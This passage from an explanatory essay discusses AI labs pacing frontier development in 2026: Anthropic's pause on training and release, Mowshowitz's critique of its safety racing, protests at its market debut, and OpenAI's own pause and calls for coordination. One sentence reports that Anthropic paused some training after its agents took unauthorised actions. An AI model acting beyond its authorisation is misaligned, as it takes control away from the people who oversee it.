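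One morning's trading is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed, may also have moved the price. The rise still suggests that investors do not automatically punish a company for holding back. Boards and executives who believe this have one less reason to hurry a release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and so encourages other companies to join both races. He considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", in which case any improvement in standards would not justify the added racing. He liked Amodei's account of how job candidates influence other companies and thought the effects were usually good. But he worried slightly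 that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not these persuaded them, so the companies they turn down may get a false impression of what matters to recruits.

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes does not. Others had already lost confidence in it. Days before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the debut more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters.

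The training delay may have little effect on the wider race because it does not bind Anthropic's competitors. Kaplan had made a similar point in February when he said that stopping alone would not help anyone. The pause on general release is useful even if it does not slow AI progress, because it keeps a more capable model from attackers until Anthropic has better classifiers.

OpenAI had also held back that year for its own reasons. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had briefly paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its own agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized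 actions* (2026). Both companies were responding to incidents involving their own models, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

OpenAI supports slowing down in principle. Mowshowitz's review of Amodei's essay has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published before Amodei announced the November pause, OpenAI called for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to change companies' incentives and help them coordinate. It promised detailed proposals soon. That position does not commit OpenAI to match a pause that Anthropic begins alone, so OpenAI could still release its next model while Anthropic waits.
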